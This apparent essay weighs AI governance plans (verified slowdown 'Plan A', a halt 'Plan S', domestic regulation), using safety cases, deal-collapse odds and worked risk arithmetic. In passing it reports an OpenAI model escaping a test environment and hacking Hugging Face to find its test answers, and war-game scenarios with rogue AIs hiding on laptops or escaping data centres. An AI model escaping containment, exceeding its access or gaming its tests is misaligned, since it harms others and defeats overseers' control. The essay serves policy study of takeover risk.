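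*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests how a single national project could use safety cases. At formal checkpoints, the project would have to make a positive case for safety before moving to the next stage. A lack of evidence of danger wouldn't be enough. Both technical staff and leaders could start an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, especially about training new models or giving existing ones more permissions.

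### Can regulators tell a good case from a bad one?

Even the best experts might not know what a convincing safety case for superintelligence would look like. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in about two to three years. He told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He also expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, which would make evidence from weaker models less reliable. If he is right, no company could write a convincing safety case today, and a strict regulator would have to reject any it received.

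A more lenient regulator might approve a dangerous system. Suppose a fifth of submitted systems are dangerous, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the safe ones and 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 8 per cent of the systems they approve will then be dangerous. To get this below 1 per cent without rejecting more safe systems, the reviewers would have to catch more than 96 per cent of the dangerous ones. Aviation regulators have improved by studying crashes, but an AI regulator might not survive its first serious mistake.

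Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to agree on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back away from superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to listen. The AI Futures Project considers a version of its scenario in which regulators accept flawed safety cases. Its main protection against this is research transparency, which would let outside scientists check the regulators' work. The project also wants regulators to ban only the most obviously dangerous practices and let companies work out the rest. This is sensible for the early steps, because it is easier to recognise a reckless training method than to certify a good one. It is less useful for the last step, when somebody has to decide whether to trust an AI with a great deal of power.

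Governments could test their reviewers before relying on them. Researchers could plant hidden faults in some models and count how many the reviewers found. A government might refuse to raise the ceiling until reviewers had found, say, 29 out of 30. If they found fewer, it would have a very good reason to wait, but even reviewers who passed might miss a fault in a much more intelligent system.

The two governments would also have to agree. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, countries end up banning whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that there is little reason to expect such a rule to produce wise decisions. The effect on safety would depend on whether one government's approval was enough. If both had to approve a case, the ceiling would rise only when the more cautious regulator was satisfied. If only one had to, developers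 would take their cases to the more permissive government.

### A direction instead of a blueprint

Safety cases need competent reviewers, and several of the other conditions also concern institutions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to identify which features of policy should matter more as superintelligence approaches. They don't describe an ideal set of institutions, because they want their conclusions to be useful to people with very different politics. They call their method a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. People with different politics start from different points, but the arrows may still form a pattern.

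In their notation, someone who now gives a goal an importance of *X* should give it *f*(*X*) in the special circumstances of superintelligence. Suppose one government spends 1 per cent of its research budget on preventing disasters and another spends 4 per cent. Both might have reason to triple their spending, to 3 and 12 per cent, without agreeing on the right amount. The method works only if the circumstances push most people in a similar direction.

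Bostrom and colleagues group their recommendations, or "desiderata", under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency means making the total benefit as large as possible, which includes taking advantage of the technology, reducing the risk of destruction by AI, preventing disastrous failures of cooperation, and reducing turbulence. For example, cooperation might fail because developers neglect safety in a race, or because countries compete by weakening protections for artificial minds, since letting companies mistreat digital workers would lower costs.

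Bostrom and colleagues leave out any advice that would defeat itself if everyone followed it. For example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals more reason to attack the other, but nobody would want a general policy of attacking each other more. This rule doesn't settle whether a country should try to build superintelligence first. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to practise solving existing global problems, but they also mention that it might be worth favouring a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. Supporters of a treaty and supporters of an American lead could both cite them.

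The desiderata are more useful for judging the details of a plan. Bostrom and colleagues would ask how much good safety work a policy produces. A two-year pause that tripled the number of safety researchers might do well by this standard, while a five-year pause that led companies to dismiss theirs would do badly. Timing still matters as one consideration among several, because they also want the benefits to arrive soon enough for people alive today to enjoy some of them. How much weight this gets depends on each person's values.

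Conditions about institutions would be better if they required results. It seems easy to check whether a law or an agency exists, but a government can create an agency and never give it enough money or staff. To test an inspectorate, the parties could hide a few clusters of chips and see whether the inspectors find them.

### When a pause and a condition disagree

Suppose the next increase in capability has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if developers go ahead now. One policy is to pause for five years and then proceed. Another is to proceed when independent reviewers put the risk at 5 per cent or less. To keep the example simple, assume that the reviewers are right. The policies then compare as follows:

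| Yearly fall in risk | When the condition allows the step | Risk when the five-year pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | After 2 years | 0.6% |
| 25% | After 4.8 years | 4.7% |
| 10% | After 13 years | 12% |
| None | Never | 20% |

If research goes very well, the condition lets developers proceed in year two, while the pause makes everyone wait another three years for better medicine and other benefits. If research goes slowly, the pause ends in year five and developers go ahead with a 12 per cent risk, even though the condition would still not be met. The two policies allow development at about the same time only if the risk falls by about a quarter each year, so anyone who proposes a five-year pause is in effect guessing that research will go at about that speed.

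The bottom row shows that a pause may achieve nothing if nobody uses the time. Companies only have to wait out a fixed pause, but under a condition they can sell a stronger model sooner if they pay for the research that makes it safe. However, a condition also rewards companies for writing persuasive but false safety cases, which is another reason to test the reviewers.

Even when a policy sets a condition instead of a date, voters, investors and other governments will want to know how long the wait is likely to be. In this example, it could be anywhere from two years to forever. A government that adopts a condition should publish its best estimate of that range and revise it as research progresses. Otherwise people may support the policy without realizing that the delay could be very long.

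Deadlines matter more if the agreement might collapse. Suppose the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, and a collapse would start a careless race with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the overall risk is about 18 per cent with the five-year pause and 22 per cent with the condition, because the agreement has nearly an even chance of collapsing within 13 years. If the yearly chance of collapse is only 2 per cent, the condition is slightly safer, with a risk of 13 per cent compared with 15 per cent for the pause. So people who agree about alignment may still disagree about deadlines because they disagree about how likely the agreement is to collapse.

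This is an argument against a fixed 5 per cent limit, but it doesn't show that five years is the right deadline. The reviewers could accept more risk if the agreement seemed about to fail. That would be reasonable in theory, but in practice it would give a government that wanted to go ahead a reason to threaten to leave, since the threat itself would loosen the limit.

A simpler compromise is to fix the review dates and leave the outcome open. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes a similar approach to reporting, with reports due at regular intervals as well as whenever compute or capability crosses a threshold. Governments might hold annual reviews and allow no more than one increase in capability between them. A company that knew it couldn't train a stronger model until the following January would gain little by cutting corners to finish in March, and everyone else would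 have some time to adapt.

The agreement would also have to specify what happens if a review ends without a decision. If the ceiling rises automatically, an impatient government can get its way by refusing to agree to anything else. If the ceiling stays put, a country that is behind can keep objecting until it has caught up. The second outcome is less dangerous when the concern is that AI might take over. But the leading country would foresee this and might ask to limit how many times its rival could object without offering new evidence.

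## Weighing a first choice against its fallbacks

Conditions for raising a capability ceiling matter only if governments agree to have one, and even the people who recommend Plan A think governments probably won't. Supporters who doubt the plan's chances have to decide what to ask for. The plan that would be best if governments adopted it can be a poor choice for a campaign, because the campaign might achieve nothing or take support away from a weaker plan that had a real chance.

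### What a campaign is worth

A campaign can make a plan more likely, and it can also change what happens if governments choose something else. A simple formula for its value is

Δ*p* × (*V* − *V*₀) + *E*

Here Δ*p* is how much the campaign raises the chance of adoption, *V* is how well things go under the plan, *V*₀ is how well they would go otherwise, and *E* is the campaign's effect on all the other paths.

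Take an invented example in which the world has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe as things stand. A treaty would raise this to 80 per cent and a domestic law to 50 per cent. A group can afford to campaign for only one of them, and its campaign would make the treaty 1 percentage point more likely or the law 5 points more likely.

| Campaign (invented numbers) | Rise in chance of adoption | Gain if adopted | Effect on other paths | Total gain |
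|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | 5 points | 10 points | None | 0.5 points |
| Treaty | 1 point | 40 points | None | 0.4 points |
| Treaty, which makes the law look moderate | 1 point | 40 points | Law 2 points more likely | 0.6 points |
| Treaty, which opponents use to discredit the law | 1 point | 40 points | Law 3 points less likely | 0.1 points |

Without side effects, the law is the better cause, even though the treaty would do four times as much good once adopted. Fairly small side effects can make the treaty the better cause.

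The formula uses the change in a plan's chance of adoption, so a low chance isn't by itself a reason to give up. A treaty with a 5 per cent chance could be an excellent cause if a good campaign would raise that to 8 per cent, while campaigning for a law that is already certain to pass can't improve its chances.

People disagree about whether some of the side effects are good or bad. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article fears that Plan A's temporary pause would help opponents of technology stop AI permanently. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Plan A is most likely to succeed by turning into a full halt. Failed negotiations could also do harm. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the short scenarios accompanying *AI 2040*, the US won't let China check American compliance, so the talks fail and the two countries end up racing or fighting.

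### The odds people have given

Hamamoto reports how likely five of the six *AI 2040* authors think each plan is, and how likely Eli Lifland thinks each is to prevent an AI takeover.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover if it does |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
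| D: full-speed race | 25–50% | 25% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in his exact figures but confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The table has no separate row for Plan S, which falls under "other".

If the midpoints of the other ranges are roughly right, the chance of takeover without Plan A is about 65 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at 15 per cent, and the authors put the odds that something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent. The overall risk would then be 62 per cent if the odds of adoption are 5 per cent, and 55 per cent if they are 20 per cent. Each percentage point added to the odds of adoption would reduce the overall risk by about half a point.

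The 15 per cent figure may be too low. The authors' individual estimates in Hamamoto's article put the chance of takeover under Plan A at 19 to 30 per cent, and takeover is only one kind of catastrophe. With Lifland's estimate of 28 per cent, an extra point of adoption is worth a little over a third of a point.

Kokotajlo revised his odds after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. According to the host of Lawfare's August interview, he raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20. Hamamoto's article, updated in late October, still gives the authors' range as 3 to 15 per cent.

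In that revision, Plan D lost ten points and Plan A gained only three, so the other seven must have gone to other plans. If all seven went to C+, then by Lifland's figures that fallback's gain would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 1.4 percentage points, as much as the three points gained by Plan A, the first choice.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Greenblatt (2025) rates Plan A the safest but would put most effort into Plans C and D. Researchers can make a bad plan safer without making it more likely. If Plan D has a 25 to 50 per cent chance of happening, lowering its risk by 2 percentage points lowers the overall risk by 0.5 to 1 point. To achieve the same reduction, a campaign to move the world from Plan D to Plan A would have to raise Plan A's chances by 1 to 2 points. An engineer at an AI company may find it much easier to make Plan D safer.

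Kokotajlo also adapts his recommendations to his audience. When he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, he recommended two measures that do not depend on China. He called for much more transparency from the AI industry and for the leading companies to shift compute away from automating AI research, reducing its share of their total from around half to something like 10 per cent.

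### When part of the ideal is missing

Governments might also adopt only part of a plan. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, it may be wrong to meet the others. The usual example is a monopoly that pollutes. It limits output to keep its price high, but it also produces more than it would if it had to pay for the damage it does, so the two faults partly cancel out. A regulator who broke up the monopoly but couldn't tax the pollution might lower prices but increase pollution so much that people were worse off.

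Ryan Greenblatt thinks Plan A is fairly safe from this problem. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and very strong transparency achieve a lot by themselves and a poor version can develop into a better one. One way to test this is to remove one part at a time:

| Missing part | What would probably happen |
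|---|---|
| Public access to research | Auditors could still enforce the limits, but the public would have to trust them |
| Spread of AI to more companies and countries | There would still be time for alignment research, but a few companies would hold more power |
| A way to destroy the new data centres | The slowdown would work while it lasted, but a collapse would start a faster race |
| Verified limits on training | Published research would help everyone race, which could be worse than having no deal |
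| Competent regulators | The ceiling would rise too soon, and people would feel safer than they were |

Greenblatt's claim looks right for the first two rows. The fourth doesn't contradict it, since he counts verification as part of the core. The third is harder to reconcile with it because of the compute overhang. If governments accepted the growth in chips but refused to put their data centres within a rival's reach, this partial Plan A might leave them worse off than a simple freeze on chips.

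Plan B is much more fragile. According to Hamamoto, the *AI 2040* team worries that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. That would keep all the drawbacks of the present race and add more concentrated power and an earlier conflict with China.

Lipsey and Lancaster's result means that a step towards the ideal isn't automatically an improvement, though it doesn't imply that partial measures usually do harm. The order of steps matters a great deal for Plan A. Governments could introduce verification first and benefit even if they got no further, but they shouldn't publish advanced research or let chips pile up before the limits work.

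### Counting on good behaviour later

Some plans are best only if the people who start them go on to make the right choices. Philosophers discuss this problem using Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter in 1986. An editor asks the professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job and could finish it, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never write the review. If he declines, someone slightly less qualified will write it. Possibilists think he should accept, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. Actualists think he should decline, because he would never write it if he accepted.

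A government choosing between Plan A and a halt is in a similar position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Plan A has an 80 per cent chance of ending well if the government stops raising the ceiling when it should, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that a halt has a 60 per cent chance. A possibilist would choose Plan A and insist on stopping in time. An actualist would choose Plan A only if the government was more than 60 per cent likely to stop in time.

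The actualist's approach applies to most real decisions about AI, because possibilism only concerns choices a person will make herself. An American president who signed Plan A in 2029 would have to leave office by January 2037. Successors would decide whether to continue the pause at top-expert level, and the Chinese government would have a say throughout. Even a possibilist should treat those decisions as things to predict, and someone campaigning from outside government controls none of them.

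A president can still make it more likely that her successors will decide well. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, prefers a moratorium to a pause for this reason. He thinks people expect development to resume after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in force until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. If Plan A's pause worked like a moratorium, a careless successor couldn't end it merely by neglecting the problem.

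### How long a deal might last

Lifland prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because of the risk of deal decline, meaning that an agreement collapses or loses most of its effect. He puts the chance of this at 35 to 40 per cent within five years, though he is very uncertain, and thinks the two outcomes contribute about equally.

If the yearly risk *r* that a deal collapses is constant, its chance of surviving for five years is (1 − *r*)⁵. A 65 per cent chance of survival therefore means that *r* = 1 − 0.65^(1/5), or 8.3 per cent a year, and a 60 per cent chance means that *r* is 9.7 per cent.

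| Years since the deal | Chance of decline by then, at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8–10% |
| 3 | 23–26% |
| 5 | 35–40% |
| 10 | 58–64% |

Friedman reports the team's own ten-year estimate, which is lower, at roughly 48 per cent. For both estimates to be right, a deal that survived its first five years would have only a 13 to 20 per cent chance of declining in the next five, or about 3 to 4 per cent a year.

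The risk could fall like this for several reasons. A review called *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that AI should become much better at enforcing agreements, and that once lie detectors work well, officials who plan to cheat will need an excuse for refusing a test. Ord thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and discourage companies from investing in the forbidden technology. But a deal has to survive new leaders, cheaper training and, under Plan A, a growing temptation to use all the new chips.

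The AI Futures Project has limited evidence from role-playing exercises. It has run about 100, but only about ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three or four of the roughly 100 games ended in the same strange situation. Most data centres had shut down under an international agreement, at least one of the two governments was running a small secret project with smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was hiding on people's laptops. Those games ran out of time before anyone learnt whether the agreement would last.

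### If the deal ends in year three

At Lifland's rates, a deal has about a one-in-four chance of declining within three years. The version of Plan S he takes most seriously would stop capability progress for at least three to five years, then resume it more slowly than Plan A would. If both deals ended after three years, they would leave the world in different positions.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
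| AI available for safety research | Better than at the start, though below top-expert level | About the same as at the start |
| Safety research completed | Potentially a great deal, because better AI helped | Three years of work with the old models |
| Other progress | AI that improves decision-making, and faster economic growth | Wider use of existing AI, and time to build institutions |
| Remaining distance to superintelligence | Shorter | Longer |
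| Chips and unused methods | Many more, unless the parties destroy the new data centres | Fewer, especially if the halt limits chip production |

Lifland thinks the first three rows favour Plan A by enough to outweigh the others. He would still prefer a failed Plan S to Plan D, because the attempt would have gained some time.

Which plan is safer depends on how likely the deal is to last. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the deal lasts, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent under Plan A and 10 per cent under Plan S, because Plan S gives regulators fewer chances to approve something dangerous. If the deal collapses, the risk is 50 per cent under Plan A and 65 per cent under Plan S, because Plan A would have produced more safety research.

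| Chance that the deal collapses | Overall risk under Plan A | Overall risk under Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 21% |
| 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 60% | 38% | 43% |

Lifland reasons similarly. If decline were very unlikely, he would rate the two plans about equal and might prefer Plan S. He would still want to build superintelligence, probably within 30 to 100 years, because of pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects.

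Plan A's advantage in the bottom row depends on a collapse being less dangerous under Plan A than under Plan S. If the extra chips cancelled the benefit of the extra research, so that a collapse carried a 65 per cent risk under both plans, Plan S would be safer at any of these odds. A supporter of Plan A therefore needs good reason to think governments would destroy the new data centres, or that AI would do an enormous amount of useful safety work in the first few years.

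One deal might also be more likely to collapse than the other. Lifland guesses that a halt would be the more fragile, because better AI would help to stabilise an agreement, but he isn't confident. If the chance of collapse were 60 per cent for Plan S and 40 per cent for Plan A, the risks in the example would be 43 and 32 per cent.

Kokotajlo gives another reason to continue AI development rather than halt it. If the participating countries suspect a covert project, under Plan A they can speed up their own work enough to stay ahead of it. Under a halt, their work would stay stopped while the covert project advanced, though it might advance very slowly. In the short Plan S scenario that Hamamoto summarizes, AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, talented people leave, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

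### The case for a simpler rule

Raymond Arnold, who prefers a halt, thinks it would be much easier to carry out than Plan A. Under his preferred Plan S, nobody trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea, whereas Plan A requires regulators to keep making difficult judgements about what is safe while companies keep up their momentum. Arnold thinks that nobody yet knows how to write regulations that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones, and that Plan A therefore makes sense only if governments turn out to be surprisingly competent. He also wants people to start treating the training of a new model as dangerous, and expects that change in attitude to take several years, which is longer than Plan A's initial pause of about one year.

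Lifland agrees that the first phase of Plan S would be harder to get wrong, but answers that regulators will face the same difficult judgements whenever development resumes. But they would have had more time to prepare and could go more slowly.

Another critic in the same discussion thinks AI at the level of the best experts might be too dangerous even with the best available safeguards, and doubts that dozens of companies would use them every time. In this critic's experience, current AI is good at the parts of alignment research that weren't the bottleneck. The critic also thinks Plan A would weaken the agreement by passing a natural stopping point. A limit is easier to keep when everyone recognises it, and "no new frontier models" is easier to recognise than a ceiling that has already moved several times.

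Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. One participant thought Plan S might be modestly worse than Plan A at preventing extinction but better at preventing permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but AI keeps nearly all of the universe's resources. Two people who agree on the probabilities could therefore choose different plans if only one of them counts disempowerment as a catastrophe.

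Arnold sees less difference between the plans than this debate suggests. Both require controlling the chips and ending the race, and MIRI also expects people to build superintelligence eventually. He thinks that if governments had carried out all of Plan A, the two or three further steps to a halt wouldn't be especially difficult. A defender of Plan A replied that if MIRI's international body started approving new AI, the world would be back in Plan A. The defender's bigger complaint was that a halt would greatly slow the safety research that depends on better models.

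Since both plans begin by finding the chips and stopping new training, governments could sign an agreement before choosing between them. They would have to choose by the end of the first pause, when Plan A starts to add chips and raise the ceiling. By then they would know much more about whether inspections work and whether the other side is honest. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if it proved more feasible and more stable, but he doesn't think anyone knows yet whether it is. He says people in Washington have a good sense of what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after a few more years of AI.

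Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that it might produce evidence that would convince world leaders to switch to Plan S later. That would require people to heed the evidence, which Soares thinks is unlikely. Switching might be easier than it sounds, because a halt on new models would leave the existing ones in place, so voters could keep the dividend and the medicine those models paid for. It would be far harder if the evidence showed that the existing models were dangerous, since most of the economy would depend on them by the mid-2030s.

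### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo criticised Plan A in his essay "Selective Optimism". According to Mowshowitz, Ngo sees the scenario as an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. Many readers had the same trouble. The inspections, for example, are a recommendation, while the enormous economic growth is a prediction. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates recommendations from predictions. Mowshowitz thinks the problem has no perfect solution, because a story has to follow one path out of many.

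Optimism of this kind can also distort a comparison, for example by assuming that a wise president carries out Plan A and an ordinary one carries out Plan C. Lifland partly avoids this because his estimates are medians across good and bad versions of each plan. But a government able to negotiate and run Plan A would probably also regulate its own companies unusually well. If such a government raised C+'s chance of avoiding takeover from 45 to 55 per cent, Plan A's advantage over C+ would shrink from 27 percentage points to 17.

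Ngo also thinks the scenario reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. He would rather challenge the idea that anyone can win, because the winner would lose control of its AI. In the formula, reinforcing that story is a possible negative effect on other paths, since a reader might accept the race and reject the treaty. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. Kokotajlo had used the language of a race because Washington already thinks that way.

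The AI Futures Project considers Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", but Kokotajlo would recommend it even to an unreceptive audience. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," he said in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. One reason is that what is politically possible can change very quickly. In January 2020, hardly anyone would have predicted the unemployment benefits that the Trump administration paid during the Covid pandemic. Mowshowitz thinks more planning that month would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have called it crazy.

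In the role-playing exercises, players acting as presidents often let AI development become very dangerous, then reversed course after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre. They usually acted too late. A government with a detailed plan ready might save several months at that point, which would be a large benefit even if the plan had seemed hopeless for years.

### More than one way to succeed

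Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right for Plan A to work. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was and that Plan A was still the best plan available. Tyler John, who is working on verification technology, had the same first reaction and still wants "more nimble plans".

A plan that needs every step to succeed is fragile even when each step looks safe. One critic counted eight conditions that Google's April 2025 safety plan depends on, and noted that the real number was higher. If eight conditions were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold would be 43 per cent. The critic called for "breadth-first" plans, which combine measures that depend on different conditions, so some still work if others fail. If any one of three independent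 measures would be enough, and each had a 50 per cent chance of working, the chance of success would be 88 per cent.

Real measures are rarely independent. If there were a 40 per cent chance that governments would ignore all three, the 88 per cent would fall to about 53. Counting conditions can also mislead, because a plan with a single condition that has a 30 per cent chance of being met is less likely to succeed than the plan with eight.

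Plan A can still work if some of its parts fail. If publishing research proves impossible, auditors can see it instead. If the remote shutdown controls fail, the rival's army can reach the data centres. If alignment takes longer than expected, the pause can continue. But Plan A has no substitute for the agreement with China, so a fallback would help most there.

Kokotajlo's newer idea of regulating at home first would provide a fallback. If the United States passed good domestic rules and China never responded, the world would be in something like C+, which by Lifland's estimates is 20 points safer than Plan D. If China did respond, the two governments could make a small agreement and then a larger one. Each step would do some good even if the next one never happened. Friedman's smaller first steps would fit this approach, and he wants them backed by domestic laws that can survive a change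 of leadership.

However, fallbacks can interfere with each other. Tighter export controls might spoil talks with China, and preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres would probably harm them more. Research on verification and more technical experts in government avoid this problem and would be useful under Plans A, S and C+.

Kokotajlo also wants officials to test their plans in war games, as armed forces do. He told Lawfare that in a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the officer playing the Americans placed the American fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. His colleagues dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know about the attack, but the Americans did know and won in much the same way. In a similar exercise for Plan A, one team could try to make the deal fail in its second year, and the other teams would have to show what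 they would do next.

Ord warns against choosing a plan mainly to avoid regret. People imagine how foolish they would feel if they spent years on a project and AI arrived before they finished, so they prefer work that produces results quickly. Suppose a five-year project has an even chance of being finished before AI arrives, and would do ten times as much good as a one-year project if it is. On average it would do five times as much good, although half the people who choose it will feel they wasted their time.

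The opposite mistake is to act as if there will certainly be enough time. Ord compares governments to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. He doesn't think each person has to do both kinds of work. Someone well placed to improve safety at an AI company this year should probably stay there, and someone with a rare chance to build an international institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because superintelligence might come first.
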